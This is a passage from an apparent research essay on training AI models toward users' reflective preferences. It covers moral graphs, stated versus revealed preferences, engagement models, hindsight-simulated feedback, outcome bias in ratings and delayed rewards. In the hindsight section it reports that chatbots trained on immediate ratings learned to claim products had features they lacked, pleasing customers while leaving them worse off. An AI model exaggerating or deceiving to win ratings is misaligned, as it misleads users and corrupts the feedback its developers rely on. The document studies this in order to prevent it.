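By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B. This could be because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances B with other important values. Suppose one card about quarrels with a sister reads "tell her exactly how angry I am" and another reads "tell her what hurt, in a way she can answer". A person who learns to do the second may no longer need the first, because the message is still honest and the sister can now reply.

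To judge these steps, participants read short stories written by GPT-4 about someone who moves from one value to the other, and say whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The values and arrows form a *moral graph*, with a context attached to each arrow.

To find the winning values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the first vote also helps D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

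In the trial, researchers asked participants how an assistant should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and their answers produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. The graph had only one small cycle, in which the judgments about which values were wiser ran in a circle. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value's place in the graph was fair when the researchers showed it to them.

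These figures show that people liked the process, but they are weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have answered "yes" partly because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say researchers still need to measure how much a convincing story can sway people. A stricter test would show some participants a story with the change reversed. The researchers had also not yet trained a model on a moral graph, so they could not say whether users would prefer the resulting assistant.

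A moral graph lets people other than the user influence the assistant. In 60 conversations about the abortion scenario, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. People who have received cruel messages from relatives might influence the defaults for family quarrels in the same way. However, Klingefjord and colleagues say their method offers no way to resolve conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses. A sister who gives in because she dreads the next message may be in such a conflict.

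### What past choices convey better than written instructions

Interviews take time, so a developer might prefer to have users describe what they want in an empty text box instead. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works for decisions about money. They had 267 people in the United States choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and they had reason to write clearly because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus.

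The researchers then gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's 13 choices and another copy the participant's written instructions. Each copy predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new lottery problems. The copy given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given written instructions 71%. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a problem out of 13. A copy given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so neither the choices nor the instructions helped much.

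Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder problems. The instructions seem weak mainly because people find them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each participant's preferences from their first 13 choices, a copy using that description was right 73% of the time. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the participants' own.

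The average covers large differences between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, written instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Past choices had a larger advantage among people who reversed their preferences in ways that standard economic theory rules out. For example, someone might prefer a sure payment to a gamble, then switch when the chances of winning either prize shrink by the same factor. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated preferences, which they can convey through choices without having to put them into words.

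The result is evidence against relying on an empty box, but it provides little evidence about second-order preferences. Ellis and Huang scored both copies by how well they predicted a participant's next choices and didn't ask whether the participant endorsed those choices. Suppose someone writes, "I always fall for long shots, so pick the safe option for me," and then chooses two more long shots. A copy that followed the instruction would be marked wrong on both questions, even though it did what the person asked. Ellis and Huang leave such conflicts to future research, noting that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge.

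A developer could combine the two sources by having a model draft a description of the user from their past choices and asking the user to correct it. For the user with the sister, the draft might say, "You like messages that hit hard." The user could confirm this but add, "Don't write them for me when I'm angry with my family." The developer would get details that people struggle to write down, and would also learn which preferences the user endorses, which past choices alone don't show.

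The developer would still have to decide what happens when instructions and choices disagree, because current models handle such conflicts differently. When Ellis and Huang gave models both sources and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

### A user with two selves

Standard models of user behavior can't represent someone who keeps choosing what they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, represent such a person as two selves, an impulsive one that reaches for the next item, like a guest eating from a bowl of potato chips, and a thoughtful one that looks ahead. A host who refills the empty bowl may be making things worse, even if they mean well.

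Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos, but the items could also be an assistant's replies in a long conversation about the sister. Each reply is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the thoughtful self while it is still interested, and spending the same time on something else would be worth $W$. After each reply, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability $q$. Whatever the thoughtful self wants, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next reply with probability $p$. Once the thoughtful self has had enough, the user still can't leave until the impulsive self lets go, and each extra reply costs $W$. The expected benefit to the user, $S$, and the expected length of the conversation, $T$, are:

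$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Each formula has one term for the replies the thoughtful self wanted and one for those that followed on impulse. If the expected benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self foresees this and doesn't start the conversation, so both values are zero.

Suppose a wanted reply is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1:

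| Assistant | $q$ | $p$ | Wanted replies | Impulsive replies | Length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Too hard to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A developer who measures only the length of conversations would see the same increase, from five replies to nine, whether the assistant had become more interesting or just harder to put down. The user's benefit almost doubles in the first case and drops by four fifths in the second. If the developer keeps making the assistant harder to put down, conversations lengthen to about ten replies, where the user gains nothing. Beyond that, the user suddenly stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull on the impulsive self changes, the setting that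 maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

They allow that something that appeals to a user's impulsive self can also be worth more to the thoughtful one, in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while. A developer cannot tell from session length alone whether a product is both tempting and beneficial or only tempting, but asking users a question such as "Did you want the second half of that conversation?" might show which. The model includes only the user's welfare, however, so a conversation that leaves the user satisfied and newly convinced that their sister is a monster would count as a success.

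A large experiment suggests that people notice the difference when a system follows their ideal preferences. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta and colleagues built systems that personalized recommendations in real time, based on either each person's actual preferences or their ideal ones. Among 6,488 participants, recommendations based on ideal preferences received somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to consider their time well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service.

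Participants' willingness to pay matters commercially because it suggests that a company could lose some clicks and still gain. The evidence that they benefited is less conclusive because it comes from their own reports, and people who have told a system their ideals may be reluctant to admit that following them was dull. Recommending content is also simpler than giving advice. A reader loses very little by ignoring a worthy recommendation, but an assistant that withholds a message may leave a user unable to say something that needed saying.

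### Why should the endorsed preference win?

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Critics of this approach doubt that the thoughtful self should have the authority to define what a person wants.

One difficulty is that people can also reject their second-order preferences. *Learning (meta-)preferences* illustrates this with two stories about dessert. In the first, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would not want to choose like this, so they might endorse the principle that an option they don't take should never affect which of the others they prefer. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this principle, because whether a slice is the second-largest depends on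 the slices left on the plate. The guest can reasonably have a third-order preference for the polite choice over the principle.

Similarly, after saying "Don't help me act on my anger", the user with the sister might notice that they have given way to her all their life, and decide that they don't want their dislike of anger to determine what they do either. The blog post gives higher-order preferences priority over lower-order ones and arbitrarily stops at the fourth order.

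There are better ways to stop. Frankfurt argued that a person who identifies decisively with a desire has settled the matter at every higher level. The moral graph avoids higher levels altogether, because participants compare two values in one context and don't need a final principle that justifies everything. A developer could also stop asking when further questions no longer change what the assistant should do. In the interview above, the question about the landlord was worth asking because it changed the stored preference. If three more cases left the preference unchanged, the interviewer could stop, even though there would always be more cases to ask about.

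Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a deeper objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that much of behavioral economics implicitly treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell causes mistakes, which an expert can remove to recover what the inner agent wants. They find this model unconvincing as both psychology and philosophy. If there is no such inner agent, a calm user is just the same person in a different mood. Calm can also distort a user's judgment. Someone who feels peaceful on Sunday may have forgotten how badly their sister behaved on Thursday.

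The best reply is to give up the claim that interviews uncover a true self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue around the same idea. On this view, an interview can help someone form a new preference. This makes the interviewer partly responsible for the answer, so a developer can't defend it as what the user wanted all along. Like a promise or a standing order, the answer has authority because the user gave it, and the user can take it back.

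Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop using preferences as the target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that it follow the norms of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should help negotiate. A good human assistant might say "Do you want to sleep on it?" without a theory of which self is the real one. People like the sister would also have a say in those norms, whereas they have none in an interview with the user. The proposal leaves open how these people would agree.

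### A mode the user can override

Overruling what a user asks for now can be paternalistic, even when the developer bases it on the user's sincere second-order preference. The danger is greatest when the developer combines many users' answers to train one model. If most people say they don't want help writing angry messages, everyone gets a calm draft, including users who have good reason to be blunt.

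The developer can avoid much of this by making the endorsed preference a setting that users turn on themselves. For example, on a calm day a user might turn on "When I'm angry with my family, show me a calmer draft first." In the next quarrel, the assistant shows the calmer draft, reminds the user why, and offers to write the cutting one if they still want it. The user can suspend the setting at any time. People who never turn it on get what they ask for, within the limits the developer sets for everyone.

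The developer has to decide how hard the override should be to use. If it takes one tap, an angry user will use it. An hour's delay would restrain an angry user better, but it would also hold up a message that the user has good reason to send at once. Frankfurt's physician might put the drug out of his own reach, and some users might want an equally strict setting. The developer could let users choose the length of the delay in advance.

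Users may also choose the wrong mode. Ellis and Huang let participants decide whether an agent should rely on their past choices or their written instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the source that better predicted their choices, which was not clearly better than chance. People may be no better at choosing between an assistant that obeys them and one that restrains them. Before a user turns on a setting, the developer could show how it would have changed five of their past conversations, so the user judges actual replies instead of an attractive description.

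Overrides would help the developer check the stored preference. If a user overrides the calm draft nine times out of ten and later stands by those messages, the preference was probably wrong or too broad. If the user regrets most of them, the preference was sound and overriding it was too easy. To tell which is true, the developer has to ask the user again after the messages have had their effect.

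The sister has no control over the mode, which protects her only until the user insists on sending the cutting message. If the developer wants to refuse some messages for her sake, it needs a rule it can justify by her interests, and it should not claim that the user secretly wanted that rule.

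## Asking users to rate an interaction after its results are known

A user who rejects the assistant's calm draft and sends their sister a cutting message will usually find out within days whether that was wise. If the user rates the interaction then, they can base the rating on how the sister reacted instead of guessing how she will. But the developer has to wait for each result, and some results are too harmful to allow for the sake of training data.

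In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid waiting for an interaction's results by simulating them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, is the most direct test so far of whether hindsight ratings train a better assistant than immediate ones. They tried it on chatbots that advise customers, so the main example here is someone buying a television.

### How hindsight simulation works

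The customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The shop sells three. The chatbot has a full list of their features, but the customer can't see it and has to ask. Training then takes five steps:

1. The customer asks which televisions have 8K resolution, and the chatbot answers.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves with nothing.
3. A language model acting as a simulator, which the researchers call a world model, works out what happens next. For example, the customer unpacks the television and finds that it doesn't have 8K.
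4. The customer, who now knows this, judges the chatbot's service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgments, as in ordinary RLHF.

During training, the customer was also a language model. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made a decision in each, and picked the shop whose service it rated as more satisfactory. These choices produced the pairs of preferred and rejected responses that RLHF needs. The researchers compared this method with a version of RLHF that leaves out step 3.

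They also varied how much the customer learns. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the television they bought has 8K. With oracle hindsight, the customer gets all the information, including what they missed by not choosing the other options.

### Why a prediction rewards false hopes

Someone who rates a shopping chatbot before the television arrives is partly rating a prediction. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on state of mind $z$. In slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define the value of the conversation in foresight and in hindsight as:

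$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}(\cdot \mid z^{W})}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Both formulas average the same benefit over possible states of the world, but with different weights. The foresight value uses the customer's beliefs, $b$, which the chatbot has just influenced. The hindsight value uses the probabilities $P^W$ that the world model assigns from its own information, $z^W$.

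Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cheapest television has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving the shop is worth 0.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Value in foresight | Value in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 90% | Buys | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

If the developer trains on ratings given before the customer knows the result, the exaggerated answer scores 0.8 higher than the honest one, and the chatbot learns to exaggerate. The exaggerated answer scores 0.8 lower than the honest one if the customer rates them afterward. The customer can be sincere both times. The first rating is high because the chatbot raised their hopes, which is easier than finding them a better television.

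The remedy works only if what the chatbot said doesn't influence the simulator's prediction of the results of the customer's actions. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot may still influence the actions themselves.

Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to help, and can even be the chatbot's own underlying model, because the chatbot has no way to make its forecast more optimistic. They are right, but the chatbot can still benefit from errors the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying would have an average hindsight value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the chatbot would again gain by persuading the customer to buy.

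The condition is also harder to meet for the message to the sister. A developer could hide the assistant's reassurances, such as "she'll thank you for being honest", from the simulator. But the simulator needs the message to predict her reaction, and the assistant wrote that too. Training would then favor drafts that get a good reaction from a simulated sister, who may be more forgiving than the real one.

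The researchers also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation has to look. If it stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards in one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes each step count for less than the one before. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. So a long enough simulation gets as close as anyone likes to the full value. The discounting does much of the work here, since harm at step 50 counts for only about half a percent of what the same harm would count for today. A developer who cares about slow damage, such as a sister who gradually stops calling, would need a discount factor closer to 1 and a much longer simulation.

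### Chatbots that satisfied customers and chatbots that helped them

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to recommend products, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation. Each conversation was about three options, each with a price and eight features, some of which were unspecified in the chatbot's list.

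A utility score measured whether the customer was really better off. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys something that fails the requirement gets −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any qualifying option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and buys one for $500 when the cheapest costs $400 gets 400/500 = 0.8.

In the simulated shop, ordinary RLHF produced a chatbot that customers rated highly but that left them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Using the chatbot's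 own small model as the simulator gave a utility of 0.12, so a less accurate simulator did little harm in this task.

The rating instructions already told the simulated customer to give the lowest score for misleading information, but the customer couldn't recognize it. Hindsight helped by supplying a missing fact, and the customer didn't need a higher standard of judgment to use it.

When the feedback was immediate, direct preference optimization did less damage than PPO, and its utility was −0.51. Direct preference optimization learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO keeps generating new responses and training on their rewards, so it has more opportunity to exploit a flawed reward.

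The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States for an online study. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with a chatbot, a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. They had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and about prices. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

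| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings. Once people learned the result, the rating of the chatbot trained by RLHF dropped by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed. A company that tested both on users and looked only at immediate satisfaction might have released the RLHF chatbot, and almost two thirds of its buyers would have regretted their purchase.

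People's immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but had no clear relation to it for the other chatbot. So a developer who trains an assistant to be honest may also get more informative thumbs-up ratings from its users.

Hindsight only improves ratings when users find out what went wrong, though, and the researchers show a case where it failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A qualified. The customer bought A, which has a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. With partial hindsight, the customer would later find that A's racks adjusted as promised but would never learn that B's did too. People usually have only partial hindsight in real life. For example, a user who sends one of two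 drafts to a sister never learns how she would have reacted to the other.

### Honesty beyond the shop

The researchers trained their models only on shopping, then also ran them on general tests of honesty and privacy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, the model trained on hindsight feedback was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback.

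On TrustLLM, a wider collection of tests, average accuracy on the hallucination tasks was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. The refusal rate for requests for private information was 0.62 originally, 0.58 after RLHF and 0.71 after RLHS. Sycophancy changed much less. The score, which measures how often answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, was 0.685 originally, 0.700 after RLHF and 0.667 after RLHS. This is weak evidence that hindsight reduces flattery. The shopping task penalized false statements about products, but not flattery itself.

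Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model picked the same shop as the human majority every time and took the same action 95% of the time. With so few scenarios, however, a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in nine attempts. The comparison also leaves out the people who disagreed with the majority.

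As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the user study. The idea has spread mainly to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that scores a recorded action twice, first with only the information the agent had when it acted, then with the consequence added. If the agent takes an apple from a cabinet in a simulated house, the second version includes the message that it picked up the apple. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a "hindsight teacher" re-evaluates each action given the task and the action's result. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message in the same way. These methods support the general principle that consequences are informative,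 but they do not test hindsight ratings, because none of them asks a person for a considered rating.

### What a shopping task leaves out

The user study is good evidence that an assistant trained on immediate ratings can learn to mislead people, and that showing raters the facts can prevent this. It is much weaker evidence about reflective preferences, because the experimenters assigned participants their goals. A person assigned the goal of buying an 8K television can't conclude a week later that they never needed one or that the chatbot should have talked them out of it.

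The result was also unusually easy to judge, because the television either had 8K or didn't. Participants found out within a study that took about five minutes, so they had no time to forget the conversation, rationalize the purchase or change their minds. They weren't spending their own money, and their choice of television affected no one else. Hindsight ratings of the message to the sister would differ in all these ways.

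For checkable facts, it is simpler to penalize false claims directly, as a developer with the product list could do. OpenAI says that correctness is one of its reward signals. Liang and colleagues didn't compare hindsight with this kind of reward. Hindsight is most valuable when nobody can write such a check in advance, but a simulator is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

### Simulated results or real ones

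Instead of using a simulator, researchers can wait until the results of an interaction are known and then ask the user to rate it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that does this for everyday chatbot conversations. BITE detects conversations on nine kinds of subject, including travel, shopping, relationships and drafting emails, and asks the user afterwards to rate qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. It asks again when it detects a related event. For example, if someone asked ChatGPT about holiday destinations and later gets a booking confirmation by email, BITE asks whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Browsing data stays on the user's computer unless they agree to share it.

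In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. Their ratings changed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed this to checking other sources and reconsidering their options, not merely to the passage of time. The trial was small, and the change in trust only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). With six qualities compared, one such result could easily arise by chance. The trial mainly shows that real follow-up is feasible.

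The study also shows the limits of real follow-up. Fewer than half of the conversations got a second rating, and the researchers acknowledge that a booking confirmation doesn't prove the chatbot influenced the booking. An extension that waits for an email would also miss some of the most important results, those in which something doesn't happen, such as when a user's sister stops answering.

Simulated results are the better choice when the outcome depends on facts that the simulator has and the assistant can't alter, such as product specifications, opening hours or the terms of a contract. They are also the only acceptable choice when bad advice could seriously hurt someone, because a developer shouldn't let people follow dangerous medical advice to see how they rate it afterwards. Simulation also makes it practical to produce thousands of comparisons, including between the results of two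 drafts of a message when a real user could send only one.

Real follow-up is necessary when the outcome depends on how a particular person reacts, or on whether the user's own wishes change. A simulator has no information about a user's sister, for example, so it would probably predict her reaction from how sisters react in the text it learned from. Real follow-up suits advice with moderate stakes and results that arrive soon enough for the user to connect them to the conversation. Few developers seem to use it. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for people's well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

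Developers can combine the two by using a small number of real results to test the simulator. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a procedure that could be adapted for this. Given a real conversation and a written description of the user, several models simulate the user, a judge compares each simulated user with the real one, and another model rewrites the description to correct the differences. A developer could similarly simulate 500 replies to messages whose real replies users have agreed to share, then compare the simulated replies with the real ones. If the simulated relatives forgive insults far more often than the real ones, the developer shouldn't train on the simulated replies.

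### How knowing the result distorts the rating

Knowing the result, whether real or simulated, changes how people see the advice that led to it. Some of that change is the reason for asking later. If a customer discovers that the chatbot lied, the rating should fall. But suppose a user sends their sister a calm message that the assistant suggested, and she replies furiously because she has just lost her job. The user may well rate the message lower, even though her reply doesn't make it a worse message. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out.

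*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a classic experiment on how outcomes affect people's ratings of decisions, with 692 participants. They read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and then they rated the decision from −3 to 3. The same decision received an average rating of 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

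The gap was wider when the physician had decided (1.36 points) than when the patient had (0.86). An assistant's role differs from both, but users may blame it more for bad luck if they feel that it made the decision for them. Telling people to ignore the outcome may not be enough, since the 44 participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count still gave ratings 0.75 points higher after a success. People's explanations don't reliably reveal the bias either. Only about one in six participants mentioned the outcome when giving their reasons.

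A developer with plenty of data can average out much of this luck. If the calm draft leads to good results more often than the cutting one, it will get a higher average rating, even though luck affects each rating. Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose risky advice works 95 times in 100 and gets a 5 each time, but ruins someone's life in the other five cases and gets a 1. Its average is 4.8, which is higher than that of cautious advice that always gets a 4, because a five-point scale doesn't go low enough to reflect the harm of a ruined life. People who rated the risky advice before knowing the result might have marked it down for the risk.

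Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, asked people about a strawberry farmer who spends her flood protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other it floods and kills three people. Participants who read about the flood judged it more probable than the others did, which largely explained why they blamed the farmer more. Similarly, a user whose sister has cut off contact may feel that any sensible assistant would have foreseen it.

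When participants saw both versions side by side, most of the difference in probability ratings disappeared. About four in five rated the two farmers' risks the same or within five points out of 100. So people don't think the result should change their estimate of the risk, but they let it do so when they see only one result, as users nearly always do. Even side by side, however, about half the participants thought the unlucky farmer deserved more punishment. Some judgments depend on outcomes because people believe they should, and a question like "How satisfied are you?" may call for that kind of judgment.

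Memory can push ratings the other way. In choice-supportive memory, people remember the option they chose as better than it was, and the one they rejected as worse. Someone who chose a house with a hole in its roof over one with a wonderful view may later remember the view as belonging to their own house. In *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research and found solid evidence that people make this kind of mistake when asked which option had a feature. They found weaker evidence that people distort facts, invent features or selectively forget them.

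One of the experiments they reviewed bears directly on assistants. People who received an option without choosing it showed no such bias, unless the experimenters had told them that the option was in their best interest. Then they misremembered in its favor about as much as people who had chosen freely. A user who trusts an assistant and follows its recommendation is in much the same position. They may remember the cutting draft as the honest one and the calm draft as feeble, and rate the assistant well for a message that did harm. (People may also remember the harm they did to others too kindly, which matters for the later section on third parties.)

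These biases won't reliably cancel out, because outcome bias depends on what happened, while choice-supportive memory depends on what the user chose or believes they chose. The memory studies covered delays of two days at most, so we can't tell from them how a month's delay would affect memory.

### Questions that separate advice from luck

Showing users the original conversation, including any drafts they rejected, can make up for faulty memory, but it can also make hindsight bias worse. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on training with simulations, reports that video replays of past events can increase the bias, possibly because they make one explanation come to mind easily. A user who rereads the cutting draft after the sister has stopped answering may think its effect was obvious from the start.

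It would therefore help to show users the transcript along with something that returns them to the moment of decision. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who had judged a probability with the outcome in mind lowered their estimates when told to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. So people can partly set aside what they know when asked to.

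A record of what the user expected at the time is also useful, because people don't remember their expectations reliably. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recollections of their own expectations shifted toward what had actually happened. Kneer and Skoczeń had people estimate the risk of a flood before revealing the result, but this reduced hindsight bias only slightly. Having an expert state the true probability worked best. A developer can provide an expert estimate of how often a dishwasher fails, but not of whether a user's sister will forgive an insult, because no expert can give those odds.

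Another remedy is to ask users to imagine how things could have gone differently. Kneer and Skoczeń found that this reduced the bias somewhat, but it may not do so by improving judgment. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, one explanation is that thinking of alternatives makes people less certain, so they choose ratings nearer the middle of the scale. In that case, the developer would lose useful information as the bias decreased.

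A follow-up about the message to the sister could put these findings together like this:

| When | What the user sees or answers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| On sending the message | "How do you expect her to react?" | Keeps a record that memory can't alter |
| A week later, first | The conversation, both drafts and the recorded expectation | Corrects mistaken memories of the options |
| Next | "Did the assistant get anything wrong, or leave out something it should have told you?" | Catches false or missing information |
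| Next | "Given what the assistant knew or could have asked, how good was its advice?" | Rates the advice |
| Next | "How did things turn out, and how much of that was luck?" | Gives the result its own place |
| Last | "In a similar situation, what should the assistant do?" | Asks for an instruction the user endorses |

The question about advice should ask users to judge it by what the assistant knew or could have found out. Wording it as "given what *you* knew" would undo the benefit of hindsight. The customer who bought the wrong television knew only what the chatbot had told them, and on that information the purchase was excellent. The question about how things turned out comes after the one about advice because it is likely to stir up the user's feelings. In one of the studies that Lind and colleagues reviewed, younger adults who thought about how they had felt about the options showed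 more choice-supportive memory afterwards.

The user's rating of the advice is the best candidate for training the assistant on a single response, because luck affects it least. Developers can check these ratings against how things turned out on average. If users keep praising advice that keeps ending badly, they are probably missing something. In either case, one rating covers a whole conversation, so the developer still has to work out which of the assistant's turns led to it.

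In real life the sister sends only one reply, but a developer could also show the rater ten simulated replies to the same draft, perhaps seven hurt, two angry and one grateful. The rater could then judge the draft by its likely results. This uses the side-by-side comparison that worked for the farmers, though it still depends on the simulator getting the proportions roughly right.

Psychologists tested these remedies on surgery, floods and choices of houses, so a developer would need to check that they work for conversations with an assistant. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test in which people rate ten decisions and then, a week later, rate the same decisions with different outcomes. A developer could similarly give raters the same conversations twice, changing only whether the sister forgives. Answers about how things turned out should differ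 sharply between the two versions. If answers about the quality of the advice differ almost as much, raters are still judging the advice by its outcome, and the form's wording needs revising before anyone trains on the ratings.

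## Training on outcomes that arrive days or weeks later

A later judgment usually covers a whole conversation, but training has to change particular replies. Suppose the assistant wrote six replies about a user's quarrel with their sister, and ten days later the sister calls to make up. The developer learns that the outcome was good, but not which reply helped. The third reply, which asked what the sister had actually said, may have helped most, or the first may have made things worse and the other five repaired the damage. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

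Outcomes that arrive days or weeks later are harder to train on. By then, the developer may have updated the model, so the feedback applies to replies the current model would no longer write. Other events in the user's life may also have affected the outcome. *Position*, a paper that calls for models optimized for well-being, warns that as the wait grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. Its example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a harmless reply on any one evening, but repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, an effect that no rating of a single reply would show.

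A developer can wait less by accepting an earlier signal. These are the main options, from the shortest view ahead to the longest:

| Signal | How far ahead it looks | What the developer needs | What might count as success for the message to the sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's next message | One turn | Ordinary chat logs | The user replies "Perfect, sending it" |
| A simulated continuation | A few turns | A model that plays the user, and computing time | The final draft matches what the user set out to write |
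| Early behavior that predicts later behavior | Days, standing in for weeks | Complete records from past users | The user is back the next day |
| The later outcome itself | Weeks | Follow-up with each user | The two are speaking again |

### The user's next message

Users often reveal what was wrong with a reply in the message they send next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* turns that message into a training signal without asking anyone for a rating. The developer runs the model again on the same conversation, this time with the user's next message added as a hint, and checks how likely the model would now be to write each word of its original reply. The signal for each word is:

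$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

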